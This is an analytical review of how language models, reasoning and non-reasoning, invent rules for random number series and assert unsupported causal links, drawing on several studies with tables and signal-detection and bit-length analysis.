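# Apophenia-like failures in reasoning models: false patterns in noise and what chain-of-thought does about them

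## What it means to see a pattern that is not there

Apophenia is the tendency to perceive meaningful connections between unrelated things. The term comes from psychiatry, but it also covers everyday habits such as seeing a face in wood grain or a streak in roulette results. Large language models behave similarly. When asked to explain a string of random numbers or the link between two unrelated events, they often state a rule or cause that the data do not support. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might prevent this error because a false rule often fails when checked against the numbers. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer depends on what counts as a pattern that is not there.

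The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term "apophenia" in 1958, in a book on the early stages of schizophrenia. He defined it as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with an experience of abnormal meaningfulness. Chun, Brugger and Kwapil (2019) quote this definition in *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy*. Conrad's patients first felt suspense, which he compared to an actor's tension before going on stage. The tension lifted when a hidden meaning struck them as a revelation, as Ritunnano and Bortolotti (2021) recount in *Do delusions have and give meaning?* According to Slate (2014), the Swiss psychologist Peter Brugger introduced the word into English in 2001 and applied it to a general human weakness for seeing order in random configurations. Only the behaviour carries over to language models, since their output can contain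 unwarranted connections without our having to assume that the models feel anything about them.

Francis Bacon wrote in *Novum Organum* (1620) that the human understanding is prone to suppose "more order and regularity in the world than it finds", and that it devises parallels for things that have none. He counted this among the Idols of the Tribe, the errors that belong to human nature in general. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from Bacon's Latin term and reports a study in which language models explained random number series. To judge that someone supposes too much order, though, we have to know how much order there is.

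### Some rule always fits

Ishikawa and colleagues use 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as their sample of a random series. They made such series by drawing integers at random between 1 and 99, so nothing connects the five numbers. Even so, a fourth-degree polynomial passes through all of them.

The way to find it is to take differences. The gaps between neighbouring terms are 31, −24, 16 and 26. The gaps between those are −55, 40 and 10, then 95 and −30, and finally a single number, −125. If that last number stays constant, one can work back up through the rows (−155, −145, −119) and arrive at the next term of the series, 51 − 119 = −68. Written as a formula, with n for the position in the series and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the rule is

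p(n) = 2 + 31·C(n−1, 1) − 55·C(n−1, 2) + 95·C(n−1, 3) − 125·C(n−1, 4).

The same procedure works for any five numbers and any continuation. For example, adding 138·C(n−1, 5) makes the sixth term 70 without changing the first five, because it equals zero at the first five positions and 138 at the sixth. Every possible next number therefore follows from some rule that also fits the first five. Ishikawa and colleagues showed their models five values partly because four or fewer are too easy to explain, for instance with a cubic, while six or more make the randomness more obvious. But a fourth-degree polynomial can fit any five points just as a cubic can fit any four, so their choice reduces the problem without removing it.

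So "no pattern" cannot mean that no rule fits the data. It could mean that a random process produced the data, which is how experimenters label the correct answers. But a random process sometimes produces order. If it happened to produce 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, a model could reasonably call the series arithmetic. For this reason, Ishikawa and colleagues excluded randomly generated series that were arithmetic or geometric from their random category.

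Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, encountered the same problem with images. Their 723 participants looked for a face or a house in noisy images, some of which were pure noise. Two of the pure-noise images drew so many "yes" answers that the researchers inspected them, found what looked like accidental facial features, and dropped the 1,130 trials that used them. A usable definition has to account for the data, the process that generated them, and what a proposed rule achieves.

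### Three kinds of false pattern

A false pattern is any rule, association or cause that a model asserts but the data do not support. The term covers failures that require quite different methods to detect.

The easiest kind to detect is a contradicted rule, which is a stated rule that at least one of the given data points violates. For the series above, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered that the terms alternate between adding 31 and subtracting 24. The first two steps fit this rule, since 2 + 31 = 33 and 33 − 24 = 9. The third does not, because 9 + 31 = 40 and the next term is 25.

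An accidental fit is a stated rule that matches all the data, but only because so many rules were available to choose from. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking produced one for the same series. In its rule, the first two terms are 2 and 33, and each later term is the square of 2n − 3, plus two if n is odd and at least five. This correctly gives 9, 25 and 49 + 2 = 51 for the next three terms. Ishikawa and colleagues annotated the answer as a correct explanation that does not match the way they generated the series. Their scoring counts such answers as successes, so their failure rates mostly reflect rules that the data contradict.

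Telling a discovery from an accidental fit requires another test, which compares the length of the rule with the length of the data. Writing down one integer between 1 and 99 takes log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so five of them take about 33 bits. A rule is worth having only if it takes fewer bits than that, including its starting values and exceptions. An arithmetic series whose first term and step are both between 1 and 9 passes easily. There are 81 such series, so specifying one takes 6.3 bits, plus a few more to say that the series is arithmetic.

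Gemini's rule explains nothing, because it takes longer to state than the list itself. It includes 2 and 33 in full, which takes 13 bits and leaves 20 for the other three numbers. In a notation of 32 symbols at five bits each, "square 2n − 3" takes six symbols, or 30 bits, even without the clause about adding two. The polynomial does no better, since it needs five coefficients to reproduce five numbers.

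The test works because there are few short descriptions. About 9.5 billion series of five such integers exist, but there are fewer than 17 million descriptions of 23 bits or less. Fewer than one series in 500 can therefore have a description that saves ten bits, so a rule that saves that much is unlikely to be a fluke. This holds only if the notation is fixed before anyone looks at the numbers. Otherwise one could introduce a symbol that means "2, 33, 9, 25, 51" and claim an enormous saving. Even with a fixed notation, borderline cases will depend on which notation was chosen, because the whole series takes only 33 bits.

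Neither arithmetic nor bit-counting settles much when the data are statements about people, companies or events. Here the failure is an unsupported association, a link between two things that a model asserts although the evidence shows none or is insufficient. Illusory correlation, which psychologists have long studied in people, is one example. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, give the idea a formal shape. For a subject M, a body of evidence S and a candidate relation r, they define

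IPP(M; S, r) = E_M(S, r) − E_evid(S, r),

that is, the strength of the relation as the subject perceives it, minus the strength that the evidence supports. A positive score means that the subject sees more of a connection than the evidence warrants.

Nobody can observe the perceived strength directly, so Mai and colleagues use a response instead and compare it with a neutral baseline. When a subject rates how closely two events in an ambiguous story are connected, on a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline is 4, which the scale labels "uncertain". The choice of baseline matters because a reader who thinks the story makes a connection somewhat likely could give a 5 without any illusion. An association is unsupported when somebody asserts it on evidence that does not establish it, even if the link is real.

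### Invented links and invented facts

A model sees a pattern that is not there when it invents a link that its information does not contain, even though each individual statement it makes may be accurate. Suppose a company's sales fell in March and its finance director resigned the same month. A model that writes "the director resigned because sales fell" has both facts right but has invented the link between them, so checking each fact separately will not reveal the error. Mai and colleagues distinguish this from the better-known failure of hallucination, in which a model states something untrue or makes up a source, person or event, and from bias, in which a model gives the wrong weight to information that is present.

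The distinction is less clear for contradicted rules. "The sequence alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24" is a false statement about five numbers in the prompt, and some researchers would classify it as a hallucination that contradicts the source text. Number series still have the advantage that the question contains everything needed to judge the answer. A model cannot fail because it lacks some fact about the world, so Ishikawa and colleagues could test pattern-finding separately from knowledge.

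### False alarms and misses

Any measurement has to track both false alarms, where the model reports a pattern that isn't there, and misses, where it overlooks one that is. A model that answered "random" to every question would have no false alarms, but it would be useless because it would miss every real pattern. The terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under noise. The theory also names the two right answers. Reporting a real pattern is a hit, and identifying noise as noise is a correct rejection.

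The theory splits performance into two quantities. Müller and Hartmann compute them for each participant as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) and c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well somebody tells signal from noise. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they demand before they say "yes", and a negative value means that they say it readily. People can shift their criterion when the payoffs for hits and false alarms change, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* points out, and their ability to see the difference stays where it was. Both quantities can also move together. In Müller and Hartmann's sample, stronger paranormal beliefs went with a greater readiness to say "yes" and with lower sensitivity.

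This matters for reasoning models because false alarms can fall for two different reasons. The invented figures below illustrate two ways to halve the false alarms of a model that initially reports a pattern in 90% of ordered series and 60% of random ones.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 10% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Tells order from noise better | 98% | 2% | 30% | 2.58 | −0.77 |
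| Is merely readier to say "random" | 69% | 31% | 30% | 1.03 | 0.01 |

In a test that uses only random series, false alarms drop from 60% to 30% in both cases, so the tester cannot tell which change took place. The two cases differ in their misses, so the test also needs real patterns, and these must be hard enough that the model sometimes misses them. If every model easily recognises a plain arithmetic series, even a large shift in readiness to report a pattern can leave the miss rate unchanged.

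The scheme also has no category for a model that correctly detects a pattern in a series but names the wrong rule. That answer counts as a hit if the task was only to say whether a pattern exists, but as a false pattern if the task was to identify the rule.

### Chains of thought and the models that write them

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A user can get one from an ordinary model, without further training, by asking it to reason step by step. Ishikawa and colleagues trace this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, to two 2022 papers, one by Wei and colleagues and one by Kojima and colleagues. Developers have since trained models to produce long chains of thought without being asked, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. These are called reasoning models. Examples are the April 2025 versions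 of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and of the Gemini model above.

Most comparisons are between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, which is an instruction-tuned chat model that answers without a trained reasoning phase. GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 are non-reasoning models. This report reserves the term "base model" for a model that its developer has only pretrained to predict text and has not yet tuned to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

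Most of the available comparisons do not involve true base models. Ishikawa and colleagues tested five models and Mai and colleagues tested nine, but none were base models. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, and a request to explain the regularity in a series presupposes that there is one. Some false patterns may therefore come from instruction tuning, but researchers cannot determine this by comparing two tuned models. A chat model and a reasoning model, even from the same company, may also differ in size, training data and tuning, and any of these could change how often a false pattern appears.

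### What writing out the steps should do

Reasoning might be expected to help because a model that writes out its steps can test a rule and drop it. Given 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, the model might propose "add 31, subtract 24", work out that the fourth term should be 40, see that it is 25, and reject the rule. It might reject a few others the same way and report that it found no pattern. A model that answers at once cannot write out such tests. For reasoning to help in this way, the chain of thought has to include the test, the test has to be correct, and the final answer has to follow from the result.

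Research on people gives some evidence that testing matters. Chun and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants tried to work out what earned them a reward, although the apparent connections were illusory. People who scored high on magical ideation, a measure of belief in improbable influences, behaved much like other participants during the task, but they tested fewer hypotheses and believed more firmly in causal rules they had never tried. The result is not especially robust. When Chun and colleagues ran a related task with 84 students, they found no association between such illusions and positive schizotypy, a broader cluster of traits that includes magical ideation.

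Longer chains of thought can also make false patterns more likely. Checking a rule against the data rules out those the data contradict, but not those that fit by accident, and a longer chain can try more candidates until one fits. If each candidate independently had a one in a thousand chance of matching the series by luck, a chain that tried 500 would find at least one accidental fit about 39% of the time. To guard against this, the chain would have to take into account the length of the rule or the number of rules already tried, as well as whether the rule fits.

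Chain-of-thought should therefore help most with contradicted rules, where one line of arithmetic can show that the rule is wrong. It is less likely to reduce accidental fits, and could even make them more common. Unsupported associations can't be checked by calculation, so a model that reasons at length about whether two events are connected may just as easily produce a more convincing explanation of why they are.

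## Rules found in random number series

Ishikawa and colleagues tested these expectations most directly in their number-series study, published in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Given random numbers, the reasoning models stated fewer rules that the numbers contradicted than the non-reasoning models did, but more rules that fit by chance. Adding one sentence to the prompt that permitted the answer "random" removed most of the false patterns in four of the five models.

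### How the test worked

Ishikawa and colleagues prepared 724 series in eight categories. Three categories are fully ordered: 81 arithmetic series, 81 geometric series and 100 "difference" series, in which the gaps between terms grow by a constant amount, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22. Three more categories, of the same sizes, contain nearly ordered series, in which one term is off by one, so the last example might become 4, 8, 11, 16, 22. The last two categories contain 100 random series each. In one, each term exceeds the previous term by a random amount between 1 and 10, and in the other, every term is a random integer between 1 and 99.

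The five models were two non-reasoning models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, and three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking. Each model saw five terms of every series and gave one answer per series, for a total of 3,620. The first prompt asked the model to "explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence". The researchers then repeated the experiment with a random-allowing prompt, which added that the model could call the series random if it found "no significant regularity".

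OpenAI's o3 also served as the judge. For each answer it received the series, the rule behind it and the model's explanation, and it chose one of four verdicts:

1. a correct explanation that matches the generating rule
2. a correct explanation that does not match the generating rule
3. an incorrect explanation
4. a statement that the series is random

Ishikawa and colleagues counted the first two verdicts as successes in every category, and the fourth as a success in all but the three fully ordered categories. An explanation could be too imprecise to regenerate the series, as long as it did not contradict the numbers.

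### Success rates under the two prompts

All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly and nearly every geometric one. Under the first prompt, GPT-4.1 explained only 36% of the difference series correctly, while the other four models explained at least 93%. Given 9, 14, 23, 36, 53, for example, it answered that each step adds the next prime number. The steps are 5, 9, 13 and 17, which grow by four each time, and 9 is not prime. A model can therefore report a false pattern in place of a real one, as well as in noise. Llama 3.3 explained 93% of these series without a reasoning phase, so the lack of one can't be the whole reason for GPT-4.1's errors.

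The models differed much more on the 100 series of independent random integers.

| Success on random series | Type | First prompt | Random-allowing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | non-reasoning | 8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | non-reasoning | 0% | 86% |
| o3 | reasoning | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reasoning | 31% | 30% |

Under the first prompt, the reasoning models averaged 42% and the non-reasoning models 4%, but the non-reasoning models' low scores depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a sentence that permitted the answer "random" raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 75 points and Llama 3.3's by 86, both more than the widest gap between any two models under the first prompt (52 points). With that sentence, both non-reasoning models did far better than o3 had done without it. Gemini's success rate did not improve.

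### Three of o3's rules

The answers show why a success rate is hard to interpret here. For the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3's rule was to reverse the digits of the previous term, then alternately add and subtract 29. The rule works for the first step, since 54 reversed is 45 and 45 + 29 = 74, but it fails at the second, where 74 reversed is 47 and 47 − 29 = 18, not 24. Ishikawa and colleagues list this contradicted rule among the failures.

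o3 described the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 as two interlaced arithmetic progressions. The numbers in odd positions (86, 59, 32) fall by 27 each time, and those in even positions (24, 48) rise by 24. The description is true, so it counts as a success. But any two numbers form an arithmetic progression, so the only coincidence is that 86, 59 and 32 are evenly spaced. Three random integers between 1 and 99 are evenly spaced about once in 200 tries, so 100 random series have roughly a 40% chance of including at least one case like this.

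o3's rule gains almost nothing by the length test. Its two starting values take 6.6 bits each, and its two steps take 7.6 bits each because a step can be negative. The total is 28.5 bits, compared with 33 for the plain list. That leaves fewer than five bits to specify that the series consists of two interlaced progressions, and a single symbol in the 32-symbol notation used earlier takes five.

The most elaborate example comes from a trial before the main experiment, in which o3 was given the series 85, 1, 3, 34, 1. It took the greatest common divisor of the digits 8 and 5, which is 1, and then their difference, which is 3. For the next term, it joined that 3 to the digital root of 8 + 5, found by adding digits until one remains (13, then 4). This gives 34, whose digits again have a greatest common divisor of 1. The rule matches every term, but it uses five operations (divisor, difference,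 digital root, joining, repeating). These would take 25 of the roughly 26 bits left after stating 85, not counting the bits needed to specify what each operation applies to.

Other answers from o3 and o4-mini drew on atomic numbers, football players, tarot, the Bible and telephone country codes. Ishikawa and colleagues report that these did not fit the series. The answers still suggest that a reasoning model can consider a wide range of possible rules.

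### Counting every asserted pattern

Ishikawa and colleagues also report how often the judge recorded a statement that the series was random. In the remaining cases, the model asserted some pattern, whether or not it fitted the numbers. A stricter count treats all of these as false patterns. This is reasonable because so few series can be described by a short rule that a set of 100 random series would rarely contain even one.

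The next table splits the asserted patterns into those the judge accepted (mostly accidental fits) and those it rejected (mostly contradicted rules). The accepted share is the success rate minus the share of "random" answers.

| Random series | First prompt: any pattern | accepted | rejected | Random-allowing prompt: any pattern | accepted | rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 3% | 92% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
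| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| o3 | 72% | 24% | 48% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 29% | 57% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 14% | 69% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

Under the first prompt, the average advantage of the reasoning models falls from 38 points to 17. The other 21 points came from rules that fit by chance. The change is largest for o4-mini, whose lead over GPT-4.1 drops from 35 points to 9. Even o3, which reported patterns least often of the five, reported one in almost three out of four random series.

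This is close to what we would expect if reasoning consists largely of testing rules against the data. On average, the reasoning models gave rejected rules for 58% of the random series, compared with 96% for the non-reasoning models. They gave accepted rules for 22%, compared with less than 2%. So the reasoning models discarded some rules that the numbers contradict, but often then found and reported one that fitted. The remaining 17-point advantage, which comes from answering "random", is real but much smaller than the success rates suggest.

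The reasoning models keep little of their advantage on these series when the prompt allows "random" as an answer. The shares of rejected rules for o3 (13%) and Llama 3.3 (14%) are nearly the same. The ten-point gap between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it is probably not due to chance, though not by a wide margin. On average, the three reasoning models do worse than the non-reasoning models, at 30% against 15.5%, but only because of Gemini. Its "random" answers rose from 17% to 30% while its accepted explanations fell from 14% to zero, so its share of rejected rules barely changed.

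The stricter count could be too harsh because the verdicts are ambiguous. Calling a random series random correctly describes how it arose, and Ishikawa and colleagues treat the first and fourth verdicts as equivalent for such series. If the judge gave some "random" answers the first verdict, the table wrongly counts them as accepted patterns. In the extreme case where every accepted explanation was a statement of randomness, o3's share under the first prompt would be 48% instead of 72%.

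That extreme is unlikely. In the preliminary trial, o3 gave the fourth verdict to all three answers that called a series random. It gave the first verdict to two accidental fits, including the rule about greatest common divisors, even though the prompt told it how the series had been generated. The true shares are therefore probably near those in the table, but three answers are a small sample.

### When random numbers rise

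The models recognized fewer of the other 100 random series as random, because the terms in these series always increase. This was enough to bring back most of the false patterns in the non-reasoning models. With the prompt that allowed "random" as an answer, Llama 3.3 called only 17% of the increasing series random, compared with 86% of the unrestricted ones. GPT-4.1 dropped from 83% to 38%, o3 from 87% to 56%, o4-mini from 93% to 66% and Gemini from 30% to 5%.

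Here the reasoning models from OpenAI kept a clear advantage even with permission. The judge rejected explanations from o3 for 15% of the rising series and from o4-mini for 9%, compared with 54% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for Llama 3.3. Gemini again did badly, at 60%. In a typical contradicted rule, GPT-4.1 explained 5, 8, 14, 24, 31 as alternately adding 3 and 6. The first two gaps are 3 and 6, but the next two are 10 and 7.

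The stricter count is less suitable for these series because it is true that the numbers increase by varying amounts, and Ishikawa and colleagues generated them to increase. The rejected rules are better evidence, and they suggest that reasoning helps where noise looks orderly.

### Series with one wrong term

The nearly ordered series can serve as the real patterns in a test of false alarms, because they have a pattern worth stating. Specifying an arithmetic series takes 6.3 bits, and saying which of its five terms is off, and in which direction, takes at most 3.3 more. Naming the type of series adds a few bits, but the total is still far below 33 bits. The ideal answer is similar to Gemini's explanation of 1, −5, 25, −125, 626, which described the series as powers of −5 with a fifth term one greater than the rule gives.

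Under the first prompt, no model called any of these 262 series random. Many answers ignored the wrong term. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 answered that each term is eight more than the last, although the final gap is seven. This is a contradicted rule by definition, but it is a milder failure than inventing a rule for noise, since the model found the real pattern and missed the exception.

Ishikawa and colleagues also count "random" as a success for these series, because they consider the series to have no clearly describable regularity. If the series do have one, "random" is a miss. The table combines the three nearly ordered categories and lists explanations that the judge accepted separately from answers of "random".

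| Nearly ordered series | Accepted rule, first prompt | Accepted rule, random-allowing prompt | Called random, random-allowing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 | 13% | 15% | 3% |
| o3 | 58% | 56% | 18% |
| o4-mini | 50% | 37% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 64% | 0% |

The reasoning models are much better at stating a rule that agrees with all five terms, under either prompt. This is their largest and most consistent advantage in the study, and Gemini shares it. When o4-mini was allowed to answer "random", its success on these series rose from 50% to 73% by the researchers' scoring, but the share it explained with an acceptable rule fell from 50% to 37%. Most of that drop came from the nearly ordered difference series, where its accepted rules fell from 64 to 27 out of 100 and its "random" answers rose from 0 to 59.

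Some of the accepted rules are also weaker than they look. For 6, 14, 23, 30, 38, o4-mini answered that the steps repeat the cycle 8, 9, 7. That fits, but a simpler description is "add 8" with the third term one too high. In the preliminary trial, Gemini said that the steps in 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 follow a repeating four-step cycle. Five numbers have only four gaps, so this is true of any five numbers. Ishikawa and colleagues marked the answer as correct, and they take the variety of accepted rules for nearly ordered series as a sign of strong performance. Where the rules resemble this one, that variety is at least as much a sign of accidental fits.

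### Better detection or a greater readiness to say "random"

Comparing answers to the nearly ordered and random series gives an estimate of sensitivity, d′, which measures how well a model tells order from noise. A hit is any answer other than "random" to a nearly ordered series, and a false alarm is any such answer to a random one. The figures below use the random-allowing prompt because without it no model missed a nearly ordered series.

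| | Hits | False alarms, unrestricted series | d′ | False alarms, rising series | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 17% | 2.1 | 62% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 14% | 3.0 | 83% | 1.0 |
| o3 | 82% | 13% | 2.0 | 44% | 1.1 |
| o4-mini | 65% | 7% | 1.9 | 34% | 0.8 |

Gemini has no row because it classified none of the nearly ordered series as random, and d′ is not finite at a hit rate of 100%.

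These numbers provide no evidence that o3 and o4-mini are better at telling order from noise than the two non-reasoning models. With the rising series as the noise, all four models have nearly the same sensitivity. The reasoning models differ mainly in their criterion. They answer "random" more readily, which lowers both their hits and their false alarms. Llama 3.3 is at the other extreme and reports a pattern in almost any series that rises, including nearly all the series that have a pattern.

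The calculation is rough, partly because it depends on the same reading of the verdicts as the stricter count. If every accepted explanation of an unrestricted random series was really a statement of randomness, d′ would be about 2.5 for o3 and 2.3 for o4-mini, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 and still behind Llama 3.3. The calculation also credits GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 with a hit whenever they report a pattern, although the rule they name is usually wrong. The two groups differ much more in their ability to find a rule that fits than in their ability to tell whether there is one.

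### Other explanations for the differences

The first prompt presupposes a regularity, which may account for part of its false-pattern rate. The prompt that allows for randomness removes that presupposition, but it also supplies the answer that counts as correct. Comparing these two prompts doesn't show how much each change contributes to the improvement.

A neutrally worded request would help to separate them, and a result from another task suggests it could have a large effect. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), a model reads records of game episodes and proposes rules to guard against failures, some of which never happened. When the researchers asked only for the rules "warranted by these episodes", the invented rules fell to 0 out of 60, a statistically significant drop (z = 4.14). The model still described the suspicious pattern in the episodes but attributed it to something else. A similar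 test for number series would ask what, if anything, connects the numbers, without mentioning randomness.

The comparison between models has a similar problem, because they differ in more than reasoning and Ishikawa and colleagues did not run any model with its reasoning switched off. Gemini is a reasoning model, yet when the prompt allowed "random" as an answer, it asserted patterns in 70% of random series, four times as often as GPT-4.1. If the study had included only Gemini and Llama 3.3, reasoning would have appeared to make false patterns more common under that prompt.

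The study also does not test chain-of-thought prompting, because the one-sentence limit kept GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 from writing out any arithmetic first. Writing it out might have led them to drop many of their contradicted rules.

The judge can also make errors. Ishikawa and colleagues compared five candidate judges with their own annotations of 21 explanations, which covered only four series. The verdicts of o3 matched theirs on 17. In three of the four mismatches, o3 only confused the two kinds of correct explanation, so it agreed with them on whether to accept or reject 20 of the 21. In the fourth, it rejected a rule from Gemini that fits the series. Gemini had explained 85, 1, 3, 34, 1 as 85 followed by a cycle of the first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers (1, 3 and 34).

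One error in 21 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%, and the researchers chose o3 because it did best on these same items, which somewhat inflates its score. o3 also graded its own answers as well as the other models'. These problems affect the share of "random" answers less than the success rate, because recognising that a sentence calls a series random requires no arithmetic. Errors in checking rules would mostly move answers between the accepted and rejected columns.

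### Later tests with sequences and rules

No published study appears to have run these series on models released in 2026. The experiment used April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and Gemini, so its percentages describe an earlier generation. In a later study by the same group, *HYDRA* (Ishikawa, Ohba and colleagues, 2026), six models had to propose a hypothesis about a realistic situation and a way to verify it. They produced valid pairs in 74.3% to 90.3% of cases, but this task differs too much from explaining random numbers to compare the rates.

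Several newer tests adapt a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which participants have to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three items. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on a version that uses word categories and found that reasoning models generally did better than instruction-tuned ones, although none came close to optimal performance. This supports the view that reasoning helps models find rules, but it reveals little about how they handle noise, since a true rule always exists. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which uses numbers, the prompt even states at the outset that the three numbers "conform to a simple rule". Such a test doesn't allow for the answer "random", so it can't produce a false alarm in which a model finds a rule in noise.

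The closest later experiment, in Ganeshan's *Where Induction Runs Out* (2026), used sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Ganeshan wrote a program that searches for a recurrence, a rule that computes each term from earlier ones, and adopts it only if it takes fewer bits than the list of terms. In one group of sequences, each with at least 40 terms available, some recurrence fitted the opening terms but none fitted the whole sequence. Ganeshan gave 20 terms of each to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and asked them to continue the sequence and give a formula, or else answer that they had found none.

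Ganeshan had predicted that the models would confidently make up formulas for this group, but they usually declined to. GPT-4o declined in 19 of 20 cases, Llama 3.3 in 17 of 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 17. Both studies included Llama 3.3, and its rate here, 89%, is close to the 86% it reached on unrestricted random series when the prompt allowed "random" as an answer. This is some evidence, from a small sample, that the effect of allowing such an answer extends beyond one prompt and one set of numbers. Ganeshan did not run a version without that option. The sequences are not random, so "no formula" is correct only for the kind of rule the program can search for.

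Confident mistakes were more common for sequences that did have a recurrence. Llama 3.3 gave a wrong continuation with a confidence of at least 4 out of 5 for 13 of 20 such sequences, against 4 of 19 without one. The figures for GPT-4o were 9 of 20 and 1 of 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed hardly any difference (3 of 17 and 2 of 17). Ganeshan attributes this to memory, because a model that recognises a published sequence may recall it with confidence. Llama 3.3 correctly continued five of the six sequences it claimed to recognise and none of the other 14. The series in the earlier study came from simple numerical recipes, so recall is a less obvious explanation for the errors there.

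Ganeshan's program also shows that five terms are weak evidence for a rule. It needs seven terms before it adopts a recurrence for the natural numbers, the Fibonacci numbers or the factorials, because it requires more data than the minimum needed to determine the rule. A person or a model can recognise an arithmetic series sooner only by assuming in advance that such series are common. When Ganeshan ran the program on 20,000 sequences, it found a recurrence that held for 30 terms in 2,780 of them. In another 1,887, a recurrence fitted the opening terms and took fewer bits than the numbers it described, but failed on later terms.

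## Associations and causes that the evidence does not support

When people ask models about medical records, companies or colleagues, a false pattern is usually an unsupported association. In tests, models mostly asserted stronger connections than their evidence supported. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced this tendency in two of the three tasks where researchers tried it, although the models still asserted stronger connections than people did. It is harder to judge how much of this is error than it is with number series, because the answer depends on what a careful reader should have concluded.

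### Judging whether a treatment works

Suppose that 60 patients have the same illness and 40 of them take a drug.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Untreated | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Psychologists measure the contingency between a possible cause and an outcome as

ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause),

that is, how often the outcome occurs with the cause, minus how often it occurs without it. For these patients, ΔP = 30/40 − 15/20 = 0. Twice as many recoveries followed treatment as followed no treatment, but only because twice as many patients took the drug.

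Causal power is an alternative to ΔP that divides ΔP by the share of untreated patients who did not recover. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) links the two measures to different assumptions about how causes combine. They can give different strengths for a real cause, but both are zero in this example.

In a contingency judgment task, participants see such cases one at a time, then rate how well the cause produces the outcome. People often give a positive rating when ΔP is zero, which psychologists call a causal illusion. The illusion is stronger when the cause or the outcome is frequent, because the two then often coincide by chance (Blanco, Gómez-Fortes and Matute, 2018, *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes in Spain and the United Kingdom*).

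Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, had 119 participants watch a light that was sometimes on and learn each time whether a fictional Mr X received an electric shock. Mr X was shocked in 75% of cases whether the light was on or off. Participants estimated the rate at 71.5% with the light on, but at only 44.8% with it off. In a second experiment, where the light and the shocks each occurred half the time, participants learned both rates accurately but still gave positive causal ratings. Ng and colleagues conclude that people have trouble combining the two rates into a causal judgment.

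Unlike most unsupported associations, this one can be checked by calculation, and a language model should find the task easier because it receives all the records at once and can count them. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, all with a ΔP of zero. The prompt asked the model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, used the same design and models but ran each list ten times.

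| | Mean rating, 2024 | Ratings of zero, 2024 | Mean rating, 2025 | Ratings of zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.2 | 0% | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The 2025 paper is not an independent replication, because its results for a single run at the models' default settings exactly match the 2024 means and standard deviations. Its figures for temperature 0, where a model's output varies least, are identical to those for ten runs at temperature 1, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

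Both papers included invented drugs and illnesses, such as the drug "Glimber" for the illness "Drizzlemorn", alongside real ones, such as paracetamol for fever. A model's high rating for paracetamol might come from its training data, but the models rated the invented drugs no lower.

The rating scale may account for part of the effect. The correct answer, zero, lies at one end, and people tend to avoid the ends of scales. In the first experiment by Ng and colleagues, the mean rating was 57 among participants whose scale ran from "no effect" to "definitely causes", and 39 among those whose scale also extended to "definitely prevents". Carro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that models may avoid extreme answers too. A model might also take "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which is 75 percent in the example above, and so answer 75 instead of zero.

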